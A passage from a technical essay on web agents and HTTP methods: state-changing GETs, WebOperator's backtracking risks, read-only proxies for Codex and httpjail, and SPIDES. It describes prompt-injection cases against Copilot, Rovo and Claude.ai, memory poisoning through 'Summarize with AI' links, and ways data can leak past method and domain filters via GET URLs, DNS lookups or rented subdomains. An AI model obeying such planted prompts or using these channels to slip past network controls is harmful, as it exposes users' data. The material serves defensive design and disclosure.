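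Without the bare GET as a check, the study would have reported 3,010 matching requests, well over twice as many as it did. But some of the 1,782 ambiguous requests may still be interchangeable. Suppose shop.example answers every call to `/remove` with "ok", whether or not the call names an item. The rewritten GET could delete item 17, and MIDE would still classify the request as ambiguous because the bare GET also returned "ok". Writes often return short, uniform answers like this, so the check that makes the strong matches credible may also exclude some of the cases that matter most to a defender.

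Most of the strong matches were probably harmless. When the requests were labelled by words in their addresses, parameters and responses, 31% fell under search or filtering and 15% under analytics. About 9% seemed to involve logging in. In total, 387 requests (31.5%) had labels that could relate to security, such as account settings, shopping carts and password changes. The labels are rough, and a request to a login page may have returned only an error.

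A matching response also doesn't prove that a write took place, because the researchers never checked whether anything changed on a server. They deliberately avoided dangerous requests, which was responsible on live sites. Their browser skipped logouts, file uploads, and any buttons or URLs with words that suggested deletion or another change. So 407 sites have at least one POST request with a working GET version, but nobody yet knows on how many of them that version can delete or buy something.

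The count of interchangeable requests is probably too low. The browser reached only what a visitor without an account can reach, and some sites may have detected and blocked it. MIDE skipped about a quarter of the recorded requests because it did not support the format of their bodies. Servers also differ in the list format they accept. PHP, for instance, uses `ids[]=17`, while Java's Spring framework uses `ids=17&ids=18`. MIDE sent both versions for JSON data but only the PHP version for ordinary forms, so it could have missed some servers that would have accepted the other.

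The study did not cover pages behind a login, where web agents mostly matter. Its percentages may be higher or lower there, because developers tend to take more care with account pages, but those pages also have far more data to change. A study of logged-in test accounts would settle this better than a larger crawl of public pages.

### Tokens that only POST checks

Golinelli and colleagues also tested whether a site's protection against forged requests still worked after they changed the method from POST to GET. They selected the 115 strong matches, on 46 sites, whose original POST contained something that looked like a CSRF token. They resent each POST without the token and with a wrong one, and did the same with the rewritten GET.

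Seven requests on two sites had the same gap as GitLab. Without a valid token, each request failed as a POST but succeeded as a GET, because the sites did not check the token on GET requests.

In 78 cases, on 25 sites, both methods accepted bad tokens. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers identified tokens by name, and names such as "state" and "nonce" also have other uses. Some sites may also use a different defence, or not enforce tokens for visitors without an account. In another 26 cases, the original POST no longer worked or the result was inconclusive. Three cases had mixed results with no clear difference between the methods, and the GET version checked its token in only one other case. The seven cases out of 115 show that the gap still exists on popular sites, but they are a poor estimate of how common it is because the test was seldom conclusive.

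The researchers did not verify that these requests write anything. If they do, neither the two sites' tokens nor the usual `SameSite=Lax` setting would have stopped a forged link, and a supervisor that filters requests by method would miss the writes too. An agent that misreads a page or follows a planted instruction can build the GET URL itself from the names of the form's fields, without finding a link to it.

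Changing the method can also expose private responses. Caches, which store copies of responses to save time, often keep responses to GET but usually not to POST. The researchers found 136 rewritten requests, on 50 sites, whose responses a cache would store without further changes. For 56 others, on nine sites, they could get the response cached by making the address look like that of a static file, such as a style sheet. If a cached response contains personal data, the cache might serve it to someone else. The researchers did not log in, so they could not test whether any of these responses contained personal data.

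### Why frameworks let this happen

For a POST to work as a GET, the application has to let the GET reach the same code, and that code has to find its parameters in the URL. Golinelli and colleagues examined the documentation of popular web frameworks and built small test applications to see which of them allow this by default. The table sorts those with a clear default on both points:

| | Can read the URL and the body together | Keeps the URL and the body separate |
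|---|---|---|
| Accepts any method unless the developer restricts it | plain PHP; general routes in Spring and ASP.NET Core | Django |
| Accepts only the methods the developer names | Laravel, Flask, Rails, Sinatra, Gin | Next.js, SvelteKit |

Plain PHP is the most permissive. A script runs for any method, and a variable called `$_REQUEST` merges parameters from the URL and the body. A developer at shop.example might write a removal script with two lines:

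```
$id = $_REQUEST["remove"];
remove_item($id);
```

The shop's page contains only a POST form for this script, and every test with the form succeeds. But anyone can also open `/saved.php?remove=17`, and the script will remove the item. The script accepts GET because it reads its input from a convenient variable that also includes URL parameters, not because anyone decided to allow removal that way.

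Spring and ASP.NET Core behave similarly if the developer writes a route without naming a method, but only for parameters in URLs and forms, not for JSON. Django also accepts any method by default, but the code has to request parameters specifically from the URL or from the body, which makes the mistake less likely. Rails is among the safer frameworks for routing, but GitHub's developers had explicitly allowed GET and POST on the same route, and no default could have prevented the mistake in their `otherwise` branch.

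In plain PHP, a safer version of the removal script takes a few more lines:

```
if ($_SERVER["REQUEST_METHOD"] !== "POST") {
    http_response_code(405);
    exit;
}
check_token($_POST["token"]);
remove_item($_POST["remove"]);
```

It accepts only POST, so it also refuses HEAD, and it takes the item number only from the body. The token check comes directly before the removal, so it applies to every request that gets that far. As with permissions, the check would be better still inside `remove_item`, where it would also cover any route someone adds later.

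MIDE's rewritten GET is also a good test for developers. Site owners can use a test account to resend each POST that writes data, once as a GET and once as a HEAD, then check the database for changes. Checking the database avoids the study's main weakness, which was having to guess from the response whether anything had changed.

Some web servers, including the widely used Nginx, can also change a request's method before forwarding it to the application. Some applications accept an `X-HTTP-Method-Override` header and treat the request as if it had the method named there. A supervisor that checks only the original method may therefore judge a different request from the one the application carries out. Defenders should disable support for the header where no client needs it, or at least have the supervisor refuse requests that carry it.

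API standards differ in how far they specify which HTTP methods can change data. Golinelli and colleagues note that SPARQL, a query language for linked data, allows GET for queries but not for updates. OData, another standard for data services, has one kind of call for reading data with GET and another for changing it with POST. JSON-RPC, a common format for remote procedure calls, doesn't specify a transport, so the developers of each service decide what the HTTP method means.

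### Links that carry a prompt

A GET can also lead to a write at an AI assistant when the link contains a prompt. Many assistants accept links such as `https://assistant.example/?q=...`, which open the page with the text after `q=` in the chat box. If the page also submits that text automatically, opening the link has the same effect as typing it and pressing Enter. The visible request is a GET for a web page, but the assistant may then search the user's email or store a memory.

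Microsoft (2026) found companies using such links for advertising. Their websites offered a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft counted 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, mainly by looking at links in email. Several of the companies gave health or financial advice, and one sold security products. Free tools that generate the buttons help explain why the practice spread.

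A stored memory is a write that can influence later conversations for months. A user who asks for the best accounting software may get a recommendation that the vendor planted. The count covers attempts, and Microsoft did not measure how many memories the assistants saved. It reported that success varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours in Copilot no longer worked. Microsoft's defences for Copilot include filtering known attack patterns, separating outside content from the user's instructions, and letting users view and delete memories. Microsoft also advised security teams to search their logs for links to assistants with words like "remember" or "trusted source". That should catch the simplest attempts, but an attacker can easily pick other words.

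Links could also be used to steal data. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) describes a flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, that let an attacker's prompt run in the user's session after one click on a link. Copilot's safeguard against sending out personal information covered only the first web request, so later requests could carry the data. According to Windows Central (2026), the researchers reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft had patched it by January 13, 2026.

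Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) later disclosed another route into Copilot. The `q` parameter only filled the chat box, but an undocumented second parameter submitted the prompt as soon as the page loaded. Copilot could then collect information from a connected mailbox and send it out by fetching a URL that contained it. That request was an ordinary GET, like those Copilot sends whenever it summarises a page. Even a GET that changes nothing can therefore do harm, because its URL can carry data to whoever runs the server. Microsoft shipped the patches on August 18, 2026, eight months after the flaw was reported. The researchers knew of no attacks that had used it.

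Atlassian's workplace assistant, Rovo, had a similar weakness. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) reports that Rovo accepted a prompt from a link without a warning or a request for confirmation, and could search connected services such as Slack and Google Workspace. Atlassian fixed the weakness before Varonis published the research in August.

The basic fix is that opening the link should only fill the text box, and a person should have to press a button to send the prompt. This resembles the confirmation page that the W3C's architecture group recommended for mailing lists in 2004. Varonis also advises vendors to treat text from a URL as untrusted for as long as the assistant works on it, since a user may press Enter without reading a long prompt. If a web agent opens the link for the user, it might press the button too, so a supervisor should hold any link that carries a prompt to an assistant.

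The person also has to see the whole prompt. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* showed that links to Anthropic's Claude.ai could contain invisible HTML tags with further instructions. Expert Insights' *Claude AI Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal Chat Data Through Hidden Prompts* (March 2026) explained that the prompt box might show only a request to summarise the news, but Claude would also receive the hidden text when the user pressed Enter. When Oasis Security published its findings, Anthropic had fixed the injection flaw but was still working on related problems.

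## WebOperator, 2025: a web agent that takes GET as harmless

WebOperator, a research agent from December 2025, has a client-side weakness related to the server-side mistakes made by GitHub and GitLab. It explores websites by trial and error and checks the HTTP methods of its own requests to decide whether it can still backtrack.

### Why a searching agent has to know what it can undo

Most web agents choose one action at a time and continue from the resulting page. A tree-search agent considers several possible next steps, tries a promising one, and returns to an earlier page if it reaches a dead end. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*. Their agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o to propose up to five actions per page and to estimate from screenshots how close it was to the goal. Search raised the success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena,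 a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted imitations of popular sites, including a shop, a forum and GitLab.

The agent returned to an earlier page by resetting the environment and repeating the actions that had led there, because the browser's Back button can lose the scroll position and any text typed into a form. Repeating actions does no harm if they only move between pages. But if the agent has placed an order, returning to the product page doesn't cancel it, and repeating the same steps may place a second one.

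Koh and colleagues listed this problem as a limitation. They wrote that a real deployment would have to keep the search away from destructive actions, which change a site irreversibly. They suggested predicting such actions with a classifier, writing rules by hand for known sites, or letting the agent rehearse in a learned model of the site.

### How WebOperator sorts actions

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes safe from destructive actions in its search. It separates temporary state, such as the scroll position or an open menu, from persistent state, such as cookies and data on the server, and calls an action destructive if it changes persistent state. It treats navigating to a new URL as safe, assuming that this leaves persistent state unchanged.

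WebOperator checks for destructive actions twice, once before acting and once after. In simplified form, the rules are:

```
before the action:
    user not logged in                      -> safe
    click on a link or other non-button     -> safe
    click on a button such as "Search"      -> safe
    click on a button that opens a popup    -> safe
    click on any other working button       -> risky
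    Enter pressed after filling in a field  -> risky
    anything else                           -> safe

after the action:
    GET requests only                       -> no write
    a POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE request    -> write
```

The first check lets the agent postpone risky actions. The agent generally tries safe ones first, and if its list of untried actions grows too long, it keeps only the most promising risky one. The rule about logins is questionable because a visitor without an account can often place an order or submit a form.

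The second check inspects the network traffic the action caused. If it finds a write, WebOperator marks all earlier page states as invalid, empties its list of untried actions, and restarts the search tree from the current page. This is a sensible precaution after a real write. For example, once shop.example has removed a lamp from the saved list, a copy of the list stored before the removal is out of date.

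Each restart also permanently reduces the number of untried actions the agent may keep, down to a minimum. After enough restarts, the agent becomes more likely to stop with the best answer it has.

### What the results measure

With GPT-4o and up to 20 steps per task, WebOperator solved 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks, the highest rate among the agents Dihan and colleagues compared. Others have since passed it. *OpAgent* (2026) reported 71.6% in February, and *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reported 73.6% in July, compared with 71.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. These scores measure task completion, and an agent that deletes something unrelated along the way may still pass, so a higher score doesn't mean the agent is better at recognising requests that change state.

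About 40% of WebOperator's successful tasks required returning to an earlier page at least once. The benefit of handling destructive actions is less clear. Dihan and colleagues added their components step by step on a subset of 155 tasks. Plain tree search solved 51.61% of them, and the success rate didn't change when the next step added both destructive-action handling and checkpoints, which are pages the agent can return to directly by URL. The agent solved four more tasks on the forum and four fewer on the map site. The map site is read-only, so that loss probably came from the checkpoints or from chance.

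A new rule for choosing between actions then raised the rate to 58.71%. The rule postpones actions labeled risky, so the labels may have contributed to the gain, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

The second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the first had flagged. This figure measures how often the second check agreed with the first, not how many flagged actions were destructive, because the second check is also a rule of thumb about HTTP methods and doesn't examine the server's data. A flagged button that only reads data by POST counts as confirmed, while one that deletes data by GET counts as a false alarm. Dihan and colleagues nonetheless call the second check "definitive" and conclude that the first is useful but not very precise.

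The figure also omits actions that the first check labelled safe, including clicks on links, where state-changing GETs are most likely. WebArena's sites are self-hosted, so researchers could measure both kinds of error by comparing the databases before and after each action.

### A missed write and a false alarm

Both errors appear when we apply the published rules to shop.example. These examples are hypothetical; Dihan and colleagues did not report them. Suppose the agent again has to find which saved items have become cheaper. The page still has the cross that removes an item by GET, but it now also has a "Compare prices" button that sends a GraphQL query by POST.

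| | Cross beside the lamp | "Compare prices" button |
|---|---|---|
| Check before the click | safe, because it is a link | risky, because it is a button |
| Request | GET `/saved?remove=17` | POST `/graphql` with a `query` |
| Check after the click | no write | write |
| What the server does | removes the lamp | reads prices |
| Search tree | keeps the old list as valid | discards all earlier pages |

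After the agent clicks the cross, its search tree still contains a list with the lamp on it, and perhaps an untried plan to open the lamp's page from there. The agent may discover the mismatch when it tries to go back, but by then the lamp is gone from the user's list. The labels also make this error more likely, because the agent prefers actions labelled safe and would tend to try the cross before the button that could answer the question.

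The false alarm harms the search but not the user's data. The agent postpones pressing the useful button, and when it does press it, discards every earlier page and untried action. An ordinary click could cause the same loss unless the agent filters out background POST requests, such as those for analytics.

The shop can prevent the missed write by rejecting removals sent by GET, though the measurements by Golinelli and colleagues suggest that agents cannot count on every site to do this. A keyword filter like the one in their crawler would help an agent only partly. That filter checked the text of controls and the URL paths of POST requests. Even if it were extended to GET links, it would miss the cross, which has no text and has the word "remove" in its URL's query string rather than its path.

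### Requests that go out before the agent decides

WebOperator could also trigger a state-changing GET without choosing it. Before scoring its candidate actions, the agent discards those that would probably fail. To test whether a URL is valid, it loads the URL in a new tab, inspects the page and closes the tab. According to the paper's appendix, the main environment stays unchanged, and the new tab belongs to the same browser context, which preserves the user's session and login.

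That is true of the page in the main tab, but not necessarily of the data on the server. The agent's page description includes link addresses, so the agent could propose going directly to `/saved?remove=17`. Loading that URL to test it would remove the lamp, even if the agent then chose a different action. Google's Web Accelerator deleted pages in much the same way in 2005.

A safer agent would test a URL without loading it, by checking its format and comparing it with links on the current page. Loading the URL in a browser context without the user's cookies would also protect the saved list, but the agent would then often see only a login page.

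### Replay in a parallel tab

Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can miss a destructive action, but they describe WebOperator's backtracking as a "reliable backup". To backtrack, the agent opens a parallel tab, loads the nearest checkpoint and repeats any remaining actions there. It compares the pages it sees with the copies it stored on the first visit. It continues in the new tab if everything matches; otherwise, it closes the tab and tries something else.

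This protects the agent from pages that have changed since its last visit. Adding it raised the success rate on the 155 tasks from 58.71% to 60.00%, a gain of two tasks. But it cannot protect the server's data if both tabs share a login. They almost certainly do, because the algorithm numbers the new tabs after those already open in the browser, and a tab without the login could not reproduce a logged-in user's pages.

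Suppose shop.example has an "Add to cart" link that adds one lamp each time someone requests it. The agent follows the link and later wants to return to the cart page. WebOperator treats a page as a checkpoint only if its URL differs from the previous page's and it looks the same after a refresh, so it has to refresh the cart page first. According to the published algorithm, the following could happen:

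| Step | Request | Lamps in the cart |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows the link | GET `/cart?add=lamp` | 1 |
| The agent refreshes the page to see if it is stable | GET `/cart?add=lamp` | 2 |
| The agent later repeats the click in a parallel tab | GET `/cart?add=lamp` | 3 |
| The agent notices a mismatch and closes the tab | none | 3 |

Refreshing the page changes the quantity, so the page doesn't qualify as a checkpoint and the agent has to repeat the click. The agent can compare the resulting page with its stored copy only after the server has responded, and closing the tab doesn't remove the extra lamps from the cart.

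The URL that removes a saved item can also become a checkpoint. The item is already gone when the agent refreshes, so the page looks stable. If the user notices the mistake and saves the lamp again in another window, the agent would remove it a second time by returning to this checkpoint.

The comparison can also miss a change, because it covers only the element the agent will use next and certain elements around it. If that element is a link in the page header, the agent probably won't notice that a lamp is missing from the list further down. It would then continue as if it had restored the earlier state.

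A read-only login would prevent all of these writes, including those from refreshes and replays. Without one, the agent should at least avoid refreshing or replaying an address until it has better evidence that the request only reads.

### Better evidence of a write

One option is to look at the data before and after an action. *Validating HTTP Semantics in REST APIs With Constructed Call Sequence Scenarios* (Sahin and Arcuri, 2026) does this to test web APIs automatically. For example, to check whether deletion works, its tool reads an item, deletes it and tries to read it again. If the last read still succeeds, the deletion didn't work. The tool found 166 existing faults in 36 real APIs using nine checks of this general kind.

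An agent at shop.example could similarly read the saved list before and after following an unfamiliar link. But it would have to know where to look, since a new permission might appear only on a settings page. Some fields, such as times, change by themselves, and those changes can look like writes. The comparison read might itself cause a write, since Sahin and Arcuri have found APIs that wrongly create data in response to GET. The agent would also learn about the removal only after it had happened.

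A comparison that ignores small differences between pages can also miss real changes. *SynWeaver* (2026), a method for generating training tasks for web agents, compares pages by URL, then by their text description, and optionally by screenshot. It removes all digits before comparing the text to avoid false differences from sources such as clocks and counters, but this also makes "Lamp, quantity 1" and "Lamp, quantity 3" identical.

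An undo function on the server would be more useful if it restored what the action changed. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for this. The server or the agent must have a complete record of the earlier state, the agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Removing a saved lamp can easily meet all three conditions, but sending a message cannot, because deleting the message doesn't make the recipient forget it.

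Even a complete copy of the earlier state isn't always safe to restore. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then simulated a later edit by someone else. Restoring the whole file from the agent's saved copy erased the later edit every time. A method that merged the changes could preserve the later edit when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and otherwise left the file unchanged. An undo for the saved list should likewise put back only the lamp, since the user may have added other items in the meantime.

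In the same study, Waghmare and Sufi also measured what a read/write distinction misses when an attacker is involved, by applying several approval rules to recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, an injected attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. A rule that required approval for writes would have stopped 18 of these actions. A stricter rule, which also required approval before an agent that had already read data contacted an address not on an approved list, would have stopped all 29. It would have caught the other 11 only because it treats web retrieval as a possible way to leak data, which a check for writes ignores. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the write rule.

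A test copy of the site would let an agent try an action without touching the user's account. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) used a coding agent to build working imitations of 149 websites for training, each with a database that programs can inspect and reset. Building a copy took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. In a small human evaluation, about 90% of the tested functions worked.

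However, these copies are unreliable for detecting state-changing GETs, because the coding agent works from screenshots, which don't show the server's code. If the original shop removes items by GET, the copy might do it by POST, and a test on the copy would miss the problem. A copy that the site's own developers make from the real code would be much more reliable.

### What agents did in 2026

Some agents still assume that clicking a link is harmless. *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing* (Dhulipala, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) describes TESSARA, a system that writes website tests. TESSARA normally treats clicking a link as reversible and pressing a submit button as irreversible. It also lists permanent deletion as irreversible, so a link labelled "Delete" could fall into either group. It would probably treat a delete link marked only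 with a cross as an ordinary link. The risk is lower if developers run the system against a test installation, as they often do with automated tests.

*Skim* (Wong, Nath and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by whether they change data rather than by HTTP method. It speeds up read-only tasks by predicting the right URL and fetching it directly, and it sends tasks that change data to an ordinary web agent. For the question about cheaper items, Skim might fetch `/saved` without clicking the cross. But if the direct fetch fails, Skim hands the task to the ordinary agent, which could still click the cross, so a request for information can still lead to a harmful click.

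Other methods try to judge the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, simulate them, much as Koh and colleagues had suggested. The defence in *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) infers them from what the page shows, such as selected options and saved settings, without access to the server. These methods could catch a link labelled "Remove" that the link rule would allow, but they have less information about the unlabelled cross.

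A few systems are more careful about what going back can restore. *Web$hell* (2026), an interface through which agents use the web, stores copies of visited pages but doesn't treat opening a copy as restoring the browser's earlier state. If it has to reopen a page, it checks that the control it needs is still there before using it, but reopening the page still sends a GET. *PrecogUI* (2026) limits recovery to reversible tasks and restores a full checkpoint only in emulators that support it. It can also go back through the interface or restart the task.

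Such recovery features are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and undoing an external effect such as a payment was even rarer. Before a rollback, the system in *Task-State Governance* (2026) shows the user which steps it would restore and marks the effects it cannot reverse automatically.

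## Codex and httpjail: limiting agents to read-only HTTP methods

WebOperator inspects a request's method only after the request has gone out. A proxy can check the method beforehand and allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. OpenAI offers such a filter as a safety setting for Codex, its coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on a computer. The software company Coder publishes httpjail, a tool that can filter any program's requests.

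The idea suits coding agents because they use the internet mainly to read, for example to download a software package or consult its documentation.

### The settings

Codex cloud runs each task in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a setup script first runs with full internet access to install what the project needs. The agent then works offline unless the user turns on access for that environment. Users who turn it on choose which domains the agent may reach and can also limit its requests to the three read-only methods.

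On a user's own computer, Codex has a separate network proxy with a "full" and a "limited" mode. Full mode is the default, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*. Limited mode allows only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, according to the proxy's README. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* lists both modes but doesn't explain what "limited" blocks.

The proxy is also off by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if a user turns on network access without the proxy, commands can reach the internet directly and without restrictions. A configuration file could therefore set limited mode while nothing enforces it. Users can test whether the filter works by having Codex send a harmless POST to a server they own. If it does, the proxy returns a 403 with a header that gives the method policy as the reason.

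httpjail runs a program in a restricted environment and checks each of its requests against a rule that the user writes. Coder's *httpjail* gives a read-only rule that fits on one line of JavaScript:

```
['GET', 'HEAD', 'OPTIONS'].includes(r.method)
```

On its own, this rule would cut most agents off from their language model, because they usually send prompts to it by POST. The user has to add an exception for the model's host, here the invented model.example:

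```
r.host === 'model.example' ||
['GET', 'HEAD', 'OPTIONS'].includes(r.method)
```

The Codex proxy needs no such exception because it handles only traffic from commands the agent runs. In *httpjail*, Willison (2025) ran Codex under a rule that allowed requests only to the model's host. The model worked normally, and the proxy blocked its attempts to fetch other addresses.

Coder still calls httpjail experimental, and how strictly httpjail filters traffic depends on the operating system. On Linux, it forces all of a program's web traffic through its proxy. On macOS, it only sets environment variables containing the proxy's address, so a program that ignores them escapes the filter.

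### What a proxy can see

With plain HTTP, the program hands the proxy the complete request:

```
GET http://shop.example/saved HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
```

The proxy reads the first word and decides. With HTTPS, the program first asks the proxy to open a tunnel:

```
CONNECT shop.example:443 HTTP/1.1
```

If the proxy allows the connection, it opens one to the shop and relays data both ways. The program and the shop encrypt their traffic end to end, including the GET or POST request. The proxy can record the host and roughly how much data went each way, but it cannot distinguish a page view from a purchase.

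The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to apply a method rule here. It presents the program with its own certificate for shop.example, reads the request, and forwards it to the real shop over a second encrypted connection. Engineers call this man-in-the-middle (MITM) interception because attackers use the same technique.

| What the proxy can read | Plain HTTP | HTTPS tunnel | HTTPS, decrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
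| Host | yes | yes | yes |
| Method | yes | no | yes |
| Path and query string | yes | no | yes |
| Headers and body | yes | no | yes |

Decryption works only if the program trusts the proxy's certificates. httpjail sets environment variables that point programs to its certificate, but some programs don't use these variables. On macOS, for example, Go programs use the system keychain, so the user may have to install the certificate there.

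The proxy can then read every password and access token that passes through it. Anyone who stole its signing key could impersonate any website to programs that trust the certificate. That matters little in a container that exists for one task, but more on a personal computer where the certificate stays installed.

### How Codex's limited mode came to allow HTTPS

OpenAI added the proxy to Codex's public code on January 23, 2026. A few days later, the README stated that limited mode blocked all HTTPS tunnels, since a program could use one to get around the method rule. Limited mode also blocked SOCKS5, a more general proxy protocol that relays connections without interpreting HTTP, for the same reason. These choices were safe but left limited mode with little practical use, because most websites use HTTPS, including the registries from which developers download packages.

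In a later version of the README, limited mode still blocks HTTPS unless the user turns on decryption. SOCKS5 remains blocked either way. OpenAI had planned to add decryption from the start, according to the notes on the original code.

Another version describes hooks, which are rules that match decrypted requests by method, path, query string and headers, but not by body. With a hook, a user could refuse `/saved?remove=17` and still allow `/saved`, though someone would first have to know that the shop removes items this way.

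Blocking tunnels is a better default than letting them through unread, because users notice a failed download but would probably never notice an unchecked POST. If OpenAI had let tunnels through, limited mode would have filtered HTTPS traffic only by domain, and an agent in that mode could have sent a POST to any permitted site.

OpenAI must have faced the same choice with Codex cloud. Its *Cloud environments* page states that all outbound traffic passes through an HTTP/HTTPS proxy. The proxy presumably decrypts HTTPS when the user restricts methods, because otherwise the setting would block the package registries on OpenAI's preset list.

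### What the filter stops

The filter blocks the HTTP methods used by ordinary form submissions, file uploads and most API writes. It also blocks GraphQL mutations and batched remote procedure calls sent by POST, however many operations they contain. It works even if an attacker has completely misled the agent, because the agent's reasons for making a request don't affect whether the proxy blocks it.

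Limiting agents to read-only HTTP methods also blocks reads that use POST. For example, the version-control program Git normally sends a POST when it copies a repository over HTTPS, so a coding agent under this rule may be unable to fetch the code it needs. A user could let the setup script fetch the code beforehand, or allow POST for that one host and accept the added risk.

A server may still change data in response to a GET request, as GitLab's did. This is less dangerous in Codex cloud than in a web agent's browser, because the container doesn't normally hold the user's cookies. OpenAI also removes the secrets configured for an environment before the agent starts work. However, some URLs that change data need no login, such as the unsubscribe links in newsletters.

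On the user's computer, commands may find access tokens in files and attach them to a GET request. Limited mode also doesn't make a logged-in browser read-only. OpenAI notes that permission profiles, which contain the limited mode setting, apply to local commands, while browser use and connected apps have their own controls.

### Data that leaves in a URL

OpenAI's guide to internet access warns of data theft with the example of a user who asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub. The bug report contains an instruction to run a command that sends the latest commit message (a programmer's note about a change) to an outside server by POST. A similar command could send source code or a password.

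A read-only filter would block that command, but an attacker could write one that sends the data in the URL of a GET request instead, as in Copilot's CoSnitch flaw. Even if the response is a 404 (page not found), the attacker can read the data in the server's log.

A URL can hold an access key. The HTTP standard recommends that software support URLs of at least 8,000 bytes, as Reschke and colleagues mention in their specification of QUERY, and an access key is usually far shorter. An agent can split a longer text across many requests.

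OpenAI's advice to limit both domains and HTTP methods is sound, but its example uses POST, so some readers may conclude that the method setting alone prevents theft.

httpjail has options that make theft slower. A rule can cap the size of a request, headers included, and a longer-running filter program can count requests to each host. Coder's examples use a cap of 1 KB and a limit of 100 requests a minute. Together these would still let about 100 KB out every minute, so they might protect a large codebase for a while but not a password. httpjail can also log the method and URL of every request, which would help an investigator find out what left by GET, unless the attacker had encrypted it.

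Data can also leak without an HTTP request, through the DNS lookups a computer uses to find a server by name. An attacker who runs the name server for a domain can read whatever the agent puts in front of that domain in a lookup. According to httpjail's launch post, which Willison quoted, the tool permitted all DNS lookups by default. Coder's documentation now lists protection against this kind of leak.

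### Why domain lists and method filters cover different risks

A domain allowlist restricts who can receive a request, and a method filter restricts what kind of request they can receive. The difference is clearest if we apply each to the same four requests:

| Request | Domain list alone | Method filter alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST with private data to an unlisted server | blocked | blocked | blocked |
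| GET with private data in the URL to an unlisted server | blocked | allowed | blocked |
| POST that publishes private data on a listed site | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| GET `/saved?remove=17` on a listed site | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The third row is a concern because many sites that programmers need also let anyone publish. In *Codex agent internet access*, Willison counted 71 domains on OpenAI's preset list, including GitHub and several package registries. He thought any of them might offer a way to get data out, so he considered the method restriction wise. OpenAI similarly notes that its local domain rules do not establish that a permitted destination is trustworthy.

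Data can still leak through GET requests when both filters are in use. Some companies let customers run their own servers under a shared domain. If the allowlist includes all of that domain's subdomains, an attacker can rent one and read the URLs requested from it. Listing exact host names is therefore safer than using wildcards.

For some tasks, the agent can avoid contacting the site. By default, Codex's web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. Because the agent sends no requests to the site, it can't trigger a state-changing link there, and the site's owner receives no URL. However, the index may be out of date, it won't contain pages behind a login, and its text can still include planted instructions.

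### SPIDES: checking what influenced a request

Neither filter checks whether a URL contains private data or whether an attacker suggested it. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracks both for agents that use a browser. It uses information-flow control, which labels content and checks the labels before any data moves.

Each element on a page gets two labels, one recording whether the site's operator vouches for the content and one listing who may receive it. At shop.example, a saved card number might be trusted but readable only by the user and the shop, while a customer's review would be public but untrusted. SPIDES initially shows the model placeholders instead of untrusted or private content. The model can ask to see the content behind a placeholder, but its later actions carry the stricter label.

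SPIDES judges browser actions and ignores HTTP methods. Opening a URL counts as sending data, so a GET gets no special treatment. The user keeps a list of trusted sites, and SPIDES assumes that the user may be logged in on any of them. In simplified form, its rules are:

```
to open a URL, click or submit on a trusted site:
    no untrusted content may have influenced the action

to do the same on any other site:
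    no untrusted content may have influenced the action,
    or the site must be allowed to receive all the data involved

if the rule is not met:
    ask the user
```

The rule for trusted sites is stricter because any click there could trigger a write. Zverev and colleagues point out that the program running the agent cannot predict what a click will do, since that depends on the page's scripts and the server.

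Suppose a review at shop.example tells the agent to open a collector.example URL that contains the user's card number. A method filter would allow the request because it is a GET. Under SPIDES, the action fails two tests. The agent is acting under untrusted influence because it has read the review, and collector.example is not allowed to receive the card number. SPIDES therefore asks the user.

SPIDES would not stop the agent from clicking the unlabelled cross beside the lamp through its own misreading, because no untrusted content would be involved.

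To test SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked imitation websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks, and ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. They let the attacker choose a model's output whenever untrusted content reached that model. SPIDES still blocked every attack, and the agents completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With SOPGuard, a defence that asks for approval when data moves between sites, 53.2% to 73.2% of the attacks succeeded.

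The perfect score follows from the design if the labels are right, and the researchers labelled these sites themselves. On the real web, site operators would have to add and maintain the labels, and a wrong label could leave data unprotected. SPIDES also generated 1.84 approval prompts per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers assumed that users always recognise an unsafe request, but real users who see almost two prompts per task will probably approve some without reading them.

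SPIDES always blocks browser tools that run arbitrary code, because nobody can determine beforehand what the code will do. A coding agent could not simply adopt these rules, since running such code is most of its job, so its developers filter its network traffic instead.

### Should a read-only filter admit QUERY?

Reschke and colleagues published QUERY, the safe method with a body, as RFC 10008 on June 15, 2026. It has the status of Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track. A search of the saved list could look like this:

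```
QUERY /saved HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Content-Type: application/json

{"cheaper_than": 20}
```

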